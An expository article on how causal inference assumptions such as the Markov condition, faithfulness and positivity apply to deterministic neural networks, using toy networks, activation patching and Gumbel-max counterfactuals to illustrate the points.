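# Causal inference assumptions in deterministic neural networks

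## A neural network as a causal model

Causal inference is the study of how to find out what causes what from observation, experiment or both. Its methods come mostly from statistics, economics, epidemiology and philosophy. They are usually applied to things like a labour market or a patient's body, where many influences go unmeasured and researchers can rarely change one factor at will. Around 2020, researchers in mechanistic interpretability began to apply the same methods to trained neural networks. Their field tries to explain how a network arrives at its answers, which quickly raises the question of which internal parts cause a given output.

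A deterministic neural network is an unusual subject for causal inference. A single run involves no randomness, researchers can inspect its connections, and a few lines of code can replace any internal value with another. The standard assumptions of causal inference exist largely to make up for the lack of these advantages. In a network, some of the assumptions may be unnecessary and others may fail, so researchers who apply the methods without checking the assumptions may draw unsupported conclusions.

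### What happens in a forward pass

A language model is a function that takes text, split into tokens (words or fragments of words), and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Evaluating the function once is called a forward pass. Almost all language models are transformers. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind study of a transformer with 7 billion parameters, sets out the arithmetic compactly.

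The model begins by turning each token into a vector, which is just a list of numbers (768 of them in GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use a great deal). This vector is the starting value of a running sum, the residual stream, and every position in the text has its own stream. A stack of layers follows, and each layer adds two more vectors to the sum. With z(k, t) for the stream at position t after layer k, the rule is

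z(k, t) = z(k − 1, t) + a(k, t) + m(k, t)

where a(k, t) comes from the layer's attention heads and m(k, t) from its feed-forward layer. An attention head takes in the streams at position t and at all earlier positions, computes a weight for each, and adds a weighted mixture of their contents to the stream at t. Attention heads are the only route by which information gets from one position to another. It only ever travels forwards, because a mask in the computation stops a later token from affecting activations at an earlier one. A feed-forward layer, or MLP, works on one position at a time: it multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies by a second matrix. After the last layer the model rescales the stream and multiplies it by one more matrix. The result is a number for each token in the vocabulary, the token's logit, and the softmax function turns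 the logits into probabilities.

The intermediate values are called activations. Training sets the numbers in the matrices, called parameters or weights, which then stay fixed. The weights and the input text determine every activation, apart from rounding differences. A chatbot can give different replies to the same question because the software draws the next token at random from the probabilities after the forward pass has produced them.

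### Structural causal models

A structural causal model has a function that computes each endogenous variable from its direct causes, and it takes the values of its exogenous variables from outside the model. McGrath and colleagues write the model as ⟨U, V, F, P(u)⟩, where U is the set of exogenous variables, V is the set of endogenous variables, F is the set of functions, and P(u) is a probability distribution over the values of U.

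The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) has a homely example, a gas grill. Three equations describe it:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The knob ranges from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and the gas connection, the igniter and "Meat on" are each 0 or 1. All four variables are exogenous. When the gas is connected, the knob is at 3, the igniter is pressed and the meat is on the grill, the equations give a gas level of 3, a flame of 3 and meat at 3 (well done). The model is deterministic, so the values of the exogenous variables determine all the others.

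The causal graph has an arrow into each variable from every variable that its function depends on. Under the exact test in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), Y is a parent of X if changing Y changes the output of X's function for at least one setting of all the other variables. The graph therefore includes an arrow from gas level to flame, even though the gas level makes no difference to the flame while the igniter is at 0. The graph contains less information than the equations, since multiplication and addition produce the same arrows.

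An intervention, written with the do-operator, replaces the function for one variable with a fixed value and leaves every other function unchanged. To apply do(Flame = 1) to the grill, we replace the equation for Flame with Flame = 1 (the encyclopedia's example is kerosene and a match). The meat now comes out at 1, or rare, but the gas level is still 3 because the intervention can only affect variables downstream of Flame.

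In most sciences, each endogenous variable has its own exogenous error term, which stands for all the causes the researchers left out. In *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines describe a circuit in which the current in one line, X3, is an exact function of X1 and X2. A researcher who cannot observe X2 will find that X3 is on in 40% of the cases where X1 is on, and never when X1 is off. The circuit is deterministic, but it looks random because X2 is missing from the data. Error terms in social science are usually interpreted as standing for omissions of this kind.

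### Observing and intervening

Storms follow low barometer readings more often than high ones, but pushing the needle down by hand does not change the weather. In symbols, P(storm | reading = low) differs from P(storm | do(reading = low)). Air pressure affects both the needle and the chance of a storm, and the intervention breaks the link from the pressure to the needle.

More data does not always close the gap between the two quantities. The philosopher James Woodward, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, compares two systems of equations. One is

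Y = aX + U, Z = bX + cY + V

and the other is

Y = aX + U, Z = dX + W, with d = b + ac and W = cU + V.

Substituting the first equation into the second shows that the two systems have the same solutions, so they imply the same correlations among X, Y and Z. They differ in the effect of do(Y = y). Raising Y by one unit raises Z by c in the upper system but leaves Z unchanged in the lower one. Only an experiment or a further assumption can decide between them. One such assumption is that the error terms are independent, which the lower system violates unless c is zero, because W contains U. In sciences where experiments are difficult to run, causal conclusions can depend heavily on assumptions about noise.

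Woodward's own theory of causation, interventionism, starts from the same contrast. Roughly, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y in the circumstances of interest. A good deal then depends on what counts as an intervention. Four conditions have to hold for a process I to be an intervention on X with respect to Y:

1. I is the only cause of X, so that X no longer responds to its previous causes.
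2. I does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X.
3. I has no cause that affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
4. I leaves every other cause of Y at its existing value, apart from those on the path from I through X to Y.

Giving a patient a drug can violate the second condition, because the act of treatment may have a placebo effect even if the drug does nothing. An experimenter who checks the air pressure before deciding where to set a barometer's needle violates the third. The needle's position will still correlate with the weather, misleadingly suggesting that the needle affects it.

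The do-operator of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, has weaker requirements. It replaces one equation with another, and its definition doesn't require that any real process could produce the new value. Woodward sees advantages in also requiring that the intervention be possible, but only in a weak sense. There must be a coherent account of what the intervention would be and what would follow from it, even if carrying it out is physically impossible.

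Critics have long complained that theories of this type are circular, since an intervention is a kind of cause. Woodward accepts that the theory cannot reduce causation to something non-causal. But the four conditions concern other relationships, such as the one between I and X, and an experimenter can check those without already knowing whether X causes Y. This reply seems fair, since otherwise it would be hard to see how anyone learns about causes from experiments.

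For a deterministic system, Woodward defines the size of X's effect on Y as the value of Y under do(X = x) minus its value under do(X = x′), in the same background circumstances. Holding the circumstances fixed matters because in a nonlinear system the same change in X can have a large effect in some circumstances and none in others.

### From network to causal model

Interpretability researchers apply these ideas directly to neural networks. As McGrath and colleagues write, "the compute graph is the causal graph".

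| In the network | In the causal model |
|---|---|
| The prompt | Exogenous variables |
| Activations and logits | Endogenous variables |
| The computation at each step, weights included | Functions |
| The computation graph | The causal graph |
| Overwriting an activation during a run | do(activation = value) |

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) works through the smallest useful case, a network with two hidden layers: H1 = f1(X), H2 = f2(H1), Y = f3(H2). The input X is the only exogenous variable. Once the input and the intervention are fixed, every value in the network is determined. Probability enters only when the researcher draws inputs or interventions at random. The researcher sets the distribution over exogenous variables by choosing a set of prompts, whereas in medicine it comes from the patient population. Any statement about how often an activation takes some value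 is therefore relative to the chosen prompts.

A researcher can overwrite part of a network's computation by setting a neuron to zero, replacing the computation of a group of units with a different function, or copying in a value from another run, usually on another prompt. The last method is called activation patching. In each case, the background circumstances in Woodward's definition of an effect are the prompt.

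The translation describes the network's own computation. McGrath and colleagues explicitly do not claim that networks form causal models of their training data or learn to reason about causes. The translation also does not determine which activations to group into one variable, so a graph can have a node for every neuron, every attention head or every layer. McGrath and colleagues chose whole layers, though they thought this was probably too coarse. The same framework covers networks that contain randomness, such as diffusion models for images, with extra exogenous variables for the noise.

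A researcher can inspect the causal structure of a neural network directly, which is not possible in an ordinary study. *Causation, Prediction, and Search* describes a 1989 study in which Rodgers and Maranto asked why some academic psychologists publish more than others. They collected data on ability, sex, the quality of the graduate programme, the first job and early publications. They tried sets of equations from economics, sociology and social psychology, each of which failed a test of fit, and then combined the pieces into a graph of eleven arrows. A search algorithm that used only the data and the time order of the variables found ten of the eleven. This result is encouraging, but researchers cannot check the graph by directly inspecting the causal structure behind an academic career.

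Anyone who has a transformer's files can write down its full causal model, because the code contains the graph and the weights complete the functions. A researcher can record every value in a run, then repeat the run with one value changed, as often as needed. McGrath and colleagues describe the difficulties as "almost the opposite" of those in most causal analysis, and Geiger and colleagues contrast networks with weather, brains and economies, where measurement and manipulation are never exact.

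Researchers lack an understanding of what a network's parts mean. Geiger and colleagues observe that all the low-level causal facts about a network are, in a sense, already available, but that they explain very little because people can't make sense of a list of billions of multiplications. Interpretability researchers therefore make claims about summaries of the network, such as that a certain head copies a name forward or that a certain direction in the residual stream represents the sum of two numbers. Causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly summarises a network, deals with such claims directly. Knowing every weight does not settle whether a summary is correct. Researchers are doing causal inference again when they test a summary on a limited set of prompts and interventions and then generalise.

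### The two-copy network

A very small network is enough to try out the assumptions by hand. Its input X is 0 or 1 with equal chance. Two internal units each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1:

- A = X
- B = X
- Y = A or B

An ordinary feedforward network can compute this. Let ReLU(v) be v when v is positive and 0 otherwise, which is a common choice of nonlinear function. Then A = ReLU(X), B = ReLU(X) and Y = 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B) give the same results. Without intervention the network has two possible runs:

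| Probability | X | A | B | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The function for Y also covers two pairs that are not in this table because neither input produces them. It gives Y = 1 for both A = 0, B = 1 and A = 1, B = 0. The graph has four arrows, X → A, X → B, A → Y and B → Y. The arrow from A to Y passes the test that Geiger and colleagues propose, because changing A from 0 to 1 while holding B at 0 changes Y. An intervention do(A = a) replaces the first equation with A = a and leaves the other two unchanged.

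This case resembles what philosophers call overdetermination, in which two people each throw a rock at a window and either rock alone would have broken it. Unlike the throwers, who decide separately, A and B get their values from the same source, so those values can differ only if someone intervenes.

### Four assumptions

Researchers who cannot look inside their system need assumptions to infer causes from data. One such assumption, the causal Markov condition, connects a causal graph with probabilities. It holds when each variable, given its direct causes, is independent of everything it does not affect. In the chain X → Y → Z, for example, someone who knows Y learns nothing further about Z from X.

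The Markov condition makes a causal graph testable against data. It also lets a researcher factor a joint distribution into one term per variable, which for the chain gives P(X) P(Y | X) P(Z | Y). Randomised trials rely on the condition too. Assigning treatment by coin toss removes its ordinary causes, so if treatment does not affect recovery, the condition implies that the two are independent. A correlation between them is therefore evidence of an effect. The usual justification for the condition is a theorem of Pearl and Verma, which derives it from the independence of the error terms.

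Causal faithfulness is the converse of the Markov condition. It requires every independence in the data to follow from the causal graph through the Markov condition, and none to come from coincidence or determinism. If X affects Z both directly and through Y, and the two effects cancel exactly, X and Z are independent even though X causes Z. A researcher who assumes faithfulness assumes that such cases don't occur, and can treat an independence as a sign that an arrow is missing. Many algorithms for learning graphs from data work this way. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines proved that, for linear systems, the parameter values that violate faithfulness have measure zero, so a value picked at random from a smooth distribution would almost never be among them. Violations remain possible, however, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats faithfulness as a methodological rule.

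"Faithfulness" has a second, unrelated meaning in interpretability. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) use it for how accurately an explanation represents a model's true reasoning process, and measure it as the share of matching interventions on which the explanation and the network give the same output. Researchers who study circuits, which are subsets of a network's parts thought to carry out a task, use it for how well the subset reproduces the whole network's behaviour. "Circuit faithfulness" is a convenient name for that score. Causal faithfulness is a relation between a graph and a probability distribution, and a network can have either kind of faithfulness without the other.

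Positivity requires that every combination of values compared in a causal estimate has a non-zero probability of occurring. If doctors never give a drug to patients over eighty, positivity fails for any estimate of the drug's effect in that age group.

The conditional probability P(A | B) is P(A and B) divided by P(B), so it is undefined when P(B) is zero. Researchers therefore need positivity to predict the result of an intervention from passive data by comparing treated and untreated people who are otherwise alike. Positivity also matters for finding the causal graph. According to a theorem of Pearl's described in the encyclopedia, the probabilities determine the graph uniquely if every possible assignment of values has positive probability, the time order of the variables is known, no common cause is missing, the Markov condition holds and the graph has no superfluous arrows.

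Modularity is the assumption that one mechanism can change without the others changing. Econometricians call such mechanisms autonomous, and Pearl's definition of an intervention assumes this autonomy.

Without modularity, a system's normal behavior would be a poor guide to its behavior after an intervention. In the barometer example, with pressure Z, needle X and storm Y, the ordinary distribution factors into P(Z) P(X | Z) P(Y | Z). To predict what happens when somebody moves the needle, a researcher replaces P(X | Z) with a new term and keeps the other two. If moving the needle also changed how pressure causes storms, the old P(Y | Z) would no longer apply, and the prediction would be wrong even though the graph and the original probabilities were right.

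## No independent noise: the Markov condition and positivity

### Why independent noise gives the Markov condition

Suppose that each variable in an acyclic causal model has the form

Xi = fi(parents of Xi, Ui)

where Ui is the variable's own error term. Pearl and Verma's theorem is that the causal Markov condition holds if these error terms are all independent of one another.

To prove this, take any variable that Xi does not affect. By substituting the equations into one another, we can write that variable as a function of error terms alone. Ui is not among them, because Ui can only affect other variables through Xi. The same is true of Xi's parents. Since the error terms are independent, the parents and the other variable together carry no information about Ui. Once we know the parents' values, only Ui can still make a difference to Xi, so the other variable can't help us predict Xi.

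The theorem does not apply if two variables share an omitted cause, since their error terms will then usually be correlated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pearl believes that large-scale systems are deterministic, and that the Markov condition holds once a model includes enough variables for the omitted causes to be independent.

Genuine chance can violate the Markov condition. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright imagines a factory whose process yields a chemical on 80% of the days it operates, purely by chance, and emits a pollutant whenever it yields the chemical. Drouet calculates in *Is determinism more favorable than indeterminism for the causal Markov condition?* that the probability of getting both the chemical and the pollutant, given that the factory is operating, is 0.8, whereas it would be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 if the two were independent given their common cause.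 A critic could restore the condition by adding a variable for whether the process works that day, but this variable would represent pure chance, not anything observable.

### Taking the noise away

A forward pass contains no such chance process, so the Markov condition is safe there. Drouet's proof for deterministic systems treats endogenous and exogenous variables separately. The parents of an endogenous variable determine its value, so given its parents it is constant and therefore independent of everything. Exogenous variables have no parents, so the Markov condition requires them to be independent of everything they do not affect, which follows if they are independent of one another.

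In the two-copy network there is only one exogenous variable, X, and it affects all the others. The Markov condition therefore holds whatever the distribution of X. The joint distribution factors as

P(X) P(A | X) P(B | X) P(Y | A, B)

and every term after the first is either 0 or 1.

Wrong graphs also satisfy the Markov condition. Suppose a researcher believes that B copies A, when it actually copies X. The researcher's graph implies the same table of runs, and each variable is still a constant given its parents. Since all four variables always have the same value, any acyclic graph with a single starting point satisfies the condition. In an ordinary study, a researcher can reject a graph when the data contain a dependence that the graph rules out. Here the condition holds but gives little basis for rejecting any graph. Determinism also produces independences that the graph does not imply,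 and *Factored space models* (2024) shows that there is generally no graph that matches the independences exactly.

### The prompt as a single variable

The second half of Drouet's proof causes problems for language models if each token counts as a separate exogenous variable. In English text, "York" follows "New" far more often than it would by chance. A graph with no arrow between the two tokens wrongly implies that they are independent. Because later tokens can't affect earlier positions, the graph also wrongly implies that the second token is independent of every activation at the first position. An arrow from the first token to the second would also be wrong, because the network does not compute one prompt token from another, so changing "New" to "Old" in the prompt does not change "York".

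The simplest solution is to treat the whole prompt as one exogenous variable whose value is a sequence of tokens. Any correlations among the tokens are then part of its distribution. Ninad, Wahl and colleagues (2025) recommend something similar for climate science in *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation*. Sea surface temperatures at neighbouring points in the Pacific may have dependent noise or be almost functions of each other, so a causal graph with a node for every point may make little sense. It can still make sense to ask whether the whole temperature field affects air pressure over the Atlantic. Researchers who write their own prompts can sometimes split them into separate exogenous variables, for example when they fill two slots in a template by separate random draws.

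Treating the prompt as one variable makes it a common cause of every activation that varies. A researcher who records only activations has therefore omitted a cause that they all share. If X is left out of the two-copy network, the "error terms" of A and B both equal X, so they are perfectly correlated, and the Markov condition fails for A, B and Y. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) describes how, more generally, leaving unmeasured confounders out of a model can make the noise terms of the remaining variables dependent.

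### Probes and correlations

Interpretability researchers often train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from a network's activations. If a probe can predict from layer 10 whether a chatbot will refuse a request, then layer 10 contains information about refusal. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this evidence does not support the conclusion that layer 10 helps to cause refusals. Earlier layers might encode some other concept that affects both the activations in layer 10 and the refusal.

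The same problem appears in the two-copy network if we add a third unit C = X with no arrow to Y. C predicts Y perfectly, yet overwriting C never changes Y. A does cause Y, but its correlation with Y overstates the effect. In ordinary runs, Y = 1 whenever A = 1 and Y = 0 whenever A = 0, so the mean of Y differs by 1 between the two groups. But do(A = 1) makes Y = 1 in every run, while do(A = 0) leaves Y = 1 in half of them, because B still copies X. The average effect of A is therefore 1/2, half the difference seen in ordinary runs.

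Controlling for a description of the prompt is only a partial remedy. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that the Markov condition can fail when variables are too coarse. If a common cause has many possible values, controlling for a label of "high" or "low" won't remove all the correlation between its effects. Similarly, comparing only prompts labelled "harmful" leaves many other differences among them that may affect both a unit and the output.

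### Why adjustment fails

When experiments are impossible, the usual way to deal with a measured confounder is adjustment. The researcher compares cases in which the confounder has the same value, then averages the results over the confounder's distribution. For the effect of A on Y with X as the confounder, the formula is

P(Y = y | do(A = a)) = Σx P(Y = y | A = a, X = x) P(X = x)

For do(A = 0), the sum includes P(Y = 1 | A = 0, X = 1). In the two-copy network, A is never 0 when X is 1, so this term is zero divided by zero and the formula is undefined. Adjusting for B instead of X doesn't help, because A = 0 and B = 1 never occur together either.

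The trouble is not just with the formula. Ordinary runs determine Y when A and B are both 0 and when they are both 1, but they provide no information about the two mixed cases. Four different functions for Y therefore fit the data perfectly:

| Function for Y | Runs with Y = 1 under do(A = 0) | Runs with Y = 1 under do(A = 1) | Average effect of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| A and B | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
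| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Passive data alone cannot show whether A is the only direct cause of Y or has no effect on it. Even a researcher who knows that both arrows into Y exist could not tell from these data which of the first two rows is correct.

The missing cases violate positivity, and more data would not supply them. *A Practical Introduction to Bayesian Estimation of Causal Effects* (2020) distinguishes random from structural violations of positivity. If a small trial happens to include no treated male diabetics, the violation is random, and a larger trial would probably fix it. A rule against treating people over eighty creates a structural violation, which would remain in a larger trial under the same rule. The violation in the two-copy network is structural and affects every value of X.

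Chen and Darwiche (2024) study the conflict between determinism and positivity in *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies*. For the adjustment formula, it is enough that P(A | X) is above zero for each value of A at each value of X that occurs, even if some combinations of the other variables are impossible. But if A is a function of X and can take more than one value, no distribution satisfies even this weaker form of positivity.

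But determinism can sometimes help. Chen and Darwiche also show that some effects become identifiable once a researcher knows that a hidden variable is a function of its parents, even without knowing which function. They remove the variable from the graph by connecting its parents directly to its children, then apply standard methods to the remaining graph. In a neural network, this procedure could remove all the internal units and leave a single arrow from prompt to output, so it wouldn't help someone who wants to know what an internal unit does.

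Positivity fails in the same way in larger networks. If H2 = f2(H1), each value of the first hidden layer allows exactly one value of the second. If a researcher adjusts for H1 to estimate the effect of a unit in H2, the unit never varies among prompts with the same value of H1, however many prompts the dataset contains. In a transformer, the output of an attention head is likewise constant given the residual streams it reads.

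Adjusting for less can bring back some variation, but it usually brings back some confounding too. An exception is when the input consists of two independent bits, X1 and X2, A depends on both, and X2 affects Y only through A. A researcher can then adjust for X1 alone and use the variation in A that comes from X2. Such cases are probably rare in transformers, because later components can usually read whatever an earlier one reads from the residual stream.

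Intervention supplies the missing cases. A researcher can run the two-copy network on X = 1, overwrite A with 0, and find that Y is still 1. Running it on X = 0 and overwriting A with 1 supplies the other one. *Efficient Neural Causal Discovery without Acyclicity Constraints* (2021) makes the general point that a deterministic variable can be exchanged for its parents in any conditional distribution, so only an intervention that breaks its link to them can identify it. But the intervention puts the network in a state that it never reaches by itself, which raises separate questions about how to interpret the result.

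### Finding the direction of an arrow

Noise also helps researchers to work out which of two correlated variables is the cause. Independence tests alone can't do this for a single pair, since X → Y and Y → X are compatible with exactly the same distributions. Additive noise models add an assumption about how the effect arises:

Y = f(X) + E, with E independent of X

Daniušis, Janzing and colleagues (2012) explain in *Inferring deterministic causal relations* that a model of this form generally won't exist in the opposite direction. A researcher can fit a model in each direction and prefer the one whose leftover noise is independent of the supposed cause. *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (2025) lists several classes of model in which such assumptions determine the whole graph.

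If E is always zero and f is invertible, both directions fit perfectly and leave no noise to examine. Daniušis and colleagues propose inferring the direction from the shape of the distribution instead. They assume that the distribution of the cause is independent of the function that produces the effect.

For example, let X be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let Y = (X + X²)/2. This function is flattest near 0, so values of Y bunch up there, and the density of Y falls from 2 at the bottom of its range to 2/3 at the top. If Y were the cause, its density would have to be highest exactly where the function from Y to X is steepest, which would be a strange coincidence. Their method measures this by averaging the logarithm of the function's slope over the distribution of the supposed cause. The average is about −0.045 from X to Y and +0.045 from Y to X, and the method selects the direction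 with the negative value. A straight-line relation between two single variables has no such asymmetry, so the method cannot infer a direction when one unit simply copies another.

The assumption is also doubtful in a trained network, because training adjusts each layer's weights to the activations the layer receives. *A theory of independent mechanisms for extrapolation in generative models* (2020) tested a version of it on a variational autoencoder, a network with an encoder that compresses images and a decoder that reconstructs them. A score of 1 means that a layer's weights are ideally independent of its input. Scores clustered near 1 in the decoder but were much more spread out in the encoder. A method that relies on this independence might therefore work in a network's decoder but fail in its encoder.

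For most interpretability work this is only a small loss, since the code already contains the causal graph. Even if a researcher defines new variables, such as directions in the residual stream, a variable in layer 12 can't affect one in layer 5 during the same forward pass.

### Discovery methods for deterministic systems

Some causal discovery methods are designed for data with deterministic relations, but they typically need randomness elsewhere in the system. The method in *On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2024) first looks for clusters of variables in which some determine others. It then runs a fast approximate search for the graph, followed by a slower exact search around the clusters. On a pharmacokinetics dataset with 32 variables and 4,194 samples, it correctly grouped height, weight and body mass index.

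The method's guarantees cover arrows among the non-deterministic variables and between those variables and the clusters. The method can't always recover the arrows inside a cluster, and a forward pass is essentially one big cluster. Li and colleagues also assume that the true graph belongs to the uniquely sparsest class of graphs that satisfy the Markov condition. The two-copy network violates this assumption because its true graph has four arrows, while the chain X → A → B → Y satisfies the Markov condition with three.

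Most work on linear models assumes that every variable has its own source of randomness, which rules out deterministic relations. *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (Yang, Ghassami and colleagues, 2021) replaces this with a weaker assumption, that an effect always has at least one source that its direct cause lacks. A variable can then be an exact function of two others, each of which contributes a different source. The method also requires linear relations and sources that statistical techniques can separate, for instance because they are independent and not normally distributed. In a network whose only source of randomness is the prompt, no unit has a source that its parents lack, so even the weaker assumption fails.

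Methods that use interventions are a better match. The neural causal discovery paper reports good results on simulated graphs in which every variable except those at the ends was deterministic. *Causal Discovery in Action* (2026) studies chain reactions, in which blocking one component stops the components that depend on it. It shows that blocking experiments can identify the structure exactly, given an assumption about how activations and failures spread. In the two-copy network, blocking A does not stop Y, because B is still there, so a researcher who blocked one unit at a time would miss both arrows into Y.

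### Noise that researchers add

The random draw of each token is part of a language model's operation, although it happens outside the forward pass. The drawn token becomes part of the input to the next pass, so each generated token in a reply has an independent error term. The softmax function also gives every token a non-zero probability, so positivity holds for the choice of the next token unless the software discards unlikely tokens before drawing. Passive data on generated text can therefore support causal estimates that passive data on activations cannot.

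In other cases the experimenter adds the noise. In causal tracing, a form of activation patching, researchers may add random numbers to the vectors for some of the prompt's tokens, which often makes the model answer incorrectly. They then restore internal values from the clean run to see which ones recover the original answer. The random numbers are a new exogenous variable, which the researcher knows completely and can reproduce. But they enter at the start of the computation and affect everything downstream, like an additional part of the prompt, so the internal units still have no error terms of their own.

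A researcher could also add independent noise to each unit. Suppose that A and B each copy X correctly 90% of the time and flip it otherwise. All combinations of X, A and B now occur, and the adjustment formula gives P(Y = 1 | do(A = 0)) = (0.1 + 0.9)/2 = 1/2, the same as in the original network. The formula works because flipping A at random is a small randomised experiment. But the noise also creates a different system, in which Y = 1 on 59% of runs instead of 50%. The two networks give the same result for do(A = 0) only because the errors at X = 0 and X = 1 cancel. In a less symmetrical network, the noisy version could give the wrong answer for the original.

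## Counterfactuals: what rerunning the network can settle

### Three levels of causal question

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Joshi and colleagues illustrate them with a chatbot that refuses some requests. About a pattern of activations in one layer, a researcher could ask:

1. Association: do refusals tend to occur when the pattern is present?
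2. Intervention: if we impose the pattern on a set of prompts, does the model refuse more of them?
3. Counterfactual: the model complied with this particular harmful prompt. Would it have refused if the pattern had been present?

Answers at one level generally don't determine the answers at the next. In the two-copy network, passive data left the effect of do(A = 0) open. A drug trial can leave a counterfactual open in the same way. Suppose that half of the treated patients recover, and so do half of the untreated ones. Let T be 1 for treatment, R be 1 for recovery, and U be an unseen trait that is 0 or 1 with equal chance. Two models fit the trial perfectly:

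- R = U, so the drug does nothing.
- R = 1 if T = U and 0 otherwise, so the drug cures half of the patients and prevents the other half from recovering.

The first model implies that a treated patient who recovered would have recovered without the drug, and the second implies that the patient would not have. A larger trial can't show which model is right, because no patient is both treated and untreated.

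### An exact answer for a single case

Pearl's method for computing a counterfactual has three steps: inferring the exogenous variables from what actually happened (abduction), intervening, and predicting the outcome with the inferred values unchanged. For the patient above, T = 1 and R = 1 imply U = 1 in both models. Setting T to 0 while keeping U = 1 gives R = 1 in the first model and R = 0 in the second.

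In a forward pass, the first step, inferring the exogenous variables, is unnecessary because the only one is the prompt, which the researcher already has. Rerunning the two-copy network on X = 1 with A set to 0 therefore gives an exact counterfactual for that run, in which Y would still have been 1. When X = 0, A is already 0 and Y is 0. The mean of Y under do(A = 0) is 1/2, which answers the level-two question but is not the value of Y in either run.

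Rerunning a transformer with one activation changed gives the exact logits the model would have produced on that prompt with that change, so the researcher can see the outcomes both with and without it. Reruns also settle the nested counterfactuals of mediation analysis, in which a unit takes the value it would have had on a different input.

Under the do-operator, "if A had been 0" means that A is set to 0 while everything upstream of A stays as it was. The phrase could also mean "if the input had been one that makes A equal 0". X and B would then both have been 0, and the output would have changed.

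### Are counterfactual claims verifiable?

Joshi and colleagues hold that counterfactual claims about language models are "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision", which seems to contradict the points above. In one of their examples, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the question is what it would have output if its layer 5 activations had been those from "The Colosseum is in". They classify activation patching as level-two evidence even for this question. In their view, patching carries out the second step of Pearl's method but lacks the structural model that the other two steps require. Abduction, the first step, would as they describe it have to find out what in the model's internal state, beyond the recorded activations, led to "Paris".

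In a deterministic forward pass, the prompt and the weights fix every activation, and the code is the structural model, so there is nothing else to infer. If "Rome" gets the highest logit in the patched run, the model would have ranked "Rome" first had the activation taken the patched value. The objection would be a good one if the researcher lacked the prompt or the weights, or if the outcome depended on a random draw. Joshi and colleagues list as an open question when patching coincides with a true counterfactual in transformers. For a named activation and a known prompt, the two seem always to coincide.

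Counterfactual claims about concepts are much harder to settle by rerunning the network. To test whether a model would have refused if it had recognised a request as harmful, a researcher must first decide which part of the network's state represents harmfulness, a problem that belongs to causal abstraction. A direction that reliably produces refusals may also encode other concepts, such as politeness or the topic of the request. If the researcher picks the wrong direction, the rerun shows exactly how changing that direction affects the output, but not whether recognising the harm would have led the model to refuse.

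If sentiment and topic always change together in the training examples, a method that learns from those changes can't separate the two. It needs examples in which one changes without the other, which the "controlled supervision" provides.

Interpretability papers often move between the two kinds of claim. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. In typical cases, the papers described patching results with words like "encodes" or "the circuit". An exact counterfactual for one prompt doesn't guarantee the same result on another, so claims about a general mechanism need evidence from many prompts.

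### Counterfactuals for sampled text

Reruns are less decisive when the outcome is generated text. If a researcher edits a model and its new reply differs from the old one, the edit may have caused the difference, or the software may have drawn different tokens by chance. To answer the counterfactual question, the researcher has to hold the random draws fixed, which requires a model of how the draws work.

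Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, use a construction known as the Gumbel-max trick. It replaces the draw from the softmax probabilities with three steps:

1. For each token in the vocabulary, draw an independent noise value from the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below x is exp(−exp(−x)).
2. Add each noise value to the token's logit.
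3. Choose the token with the highest total.

This procedure selects each token with exactly its softmax probability. All the randomness is now in the noise values, and the rest of the computation is deterministic.

For example, let a model choose between three cities, with probabilities of 0.6 for Paris, 0.3 for Rome and 0.1 for London. An edit swaps the probabilities of Paris and Rome. We can use the natural logarithms of the probabilities as logits:

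| Token | Original logit | Noise | Original total | Edited logit | Edited total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | −0.51 | 0.40 | −0.11 | −1.20 | −0.80 |
| Rome | −1.20 | 0.20 | −1.00 | −0.51 | −0.31 |
| London | −2.30 | 1.00 | −1.30 | −2.30 | −1.30 |

With the same noise, the original model outputs "Paris" and the edited model outputs "Rome". If the noise for Paris had been 1.50, the edited model would also have output "Paris".

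Usually the researcher has only the text and must infer the noise. Many combinations of noise values would have produced "Paris", so the method samples from them. With the logits above, it draws the winning total from the Gumbel distribution, then draws the other totals from Gumbel distributions shifted by each token's logit and truncated at the winning total. Subtracting the original logits gives a possible set of noise values, which the edited model reuses. Over many repetitions, the edited model outputs "Paris" half the time, compared with 30% with fresh noise.

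These percentages depend on the construction. Another way to sample is to lay the tokens end to end between 0 and 1, give each a stretch as long as its probability, and pick a random point. Given that the original model chose "Paris", the edited model's choices would be as follows:

| Sampling procedure | Paris | Rome | London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 50% | 46% | 4% |
| Random point, order Paris, Rome, London | 50% | 50% | 0% |
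| Random point, order Paris, London, Rome | 50% | 33% | 17% |

All three procedures give identical probabilities before the edit and identical probabilities after it, so no experiment on the outputs could distinguish them. They differ only in their counterfactuals, as the two models of the drug trial did.

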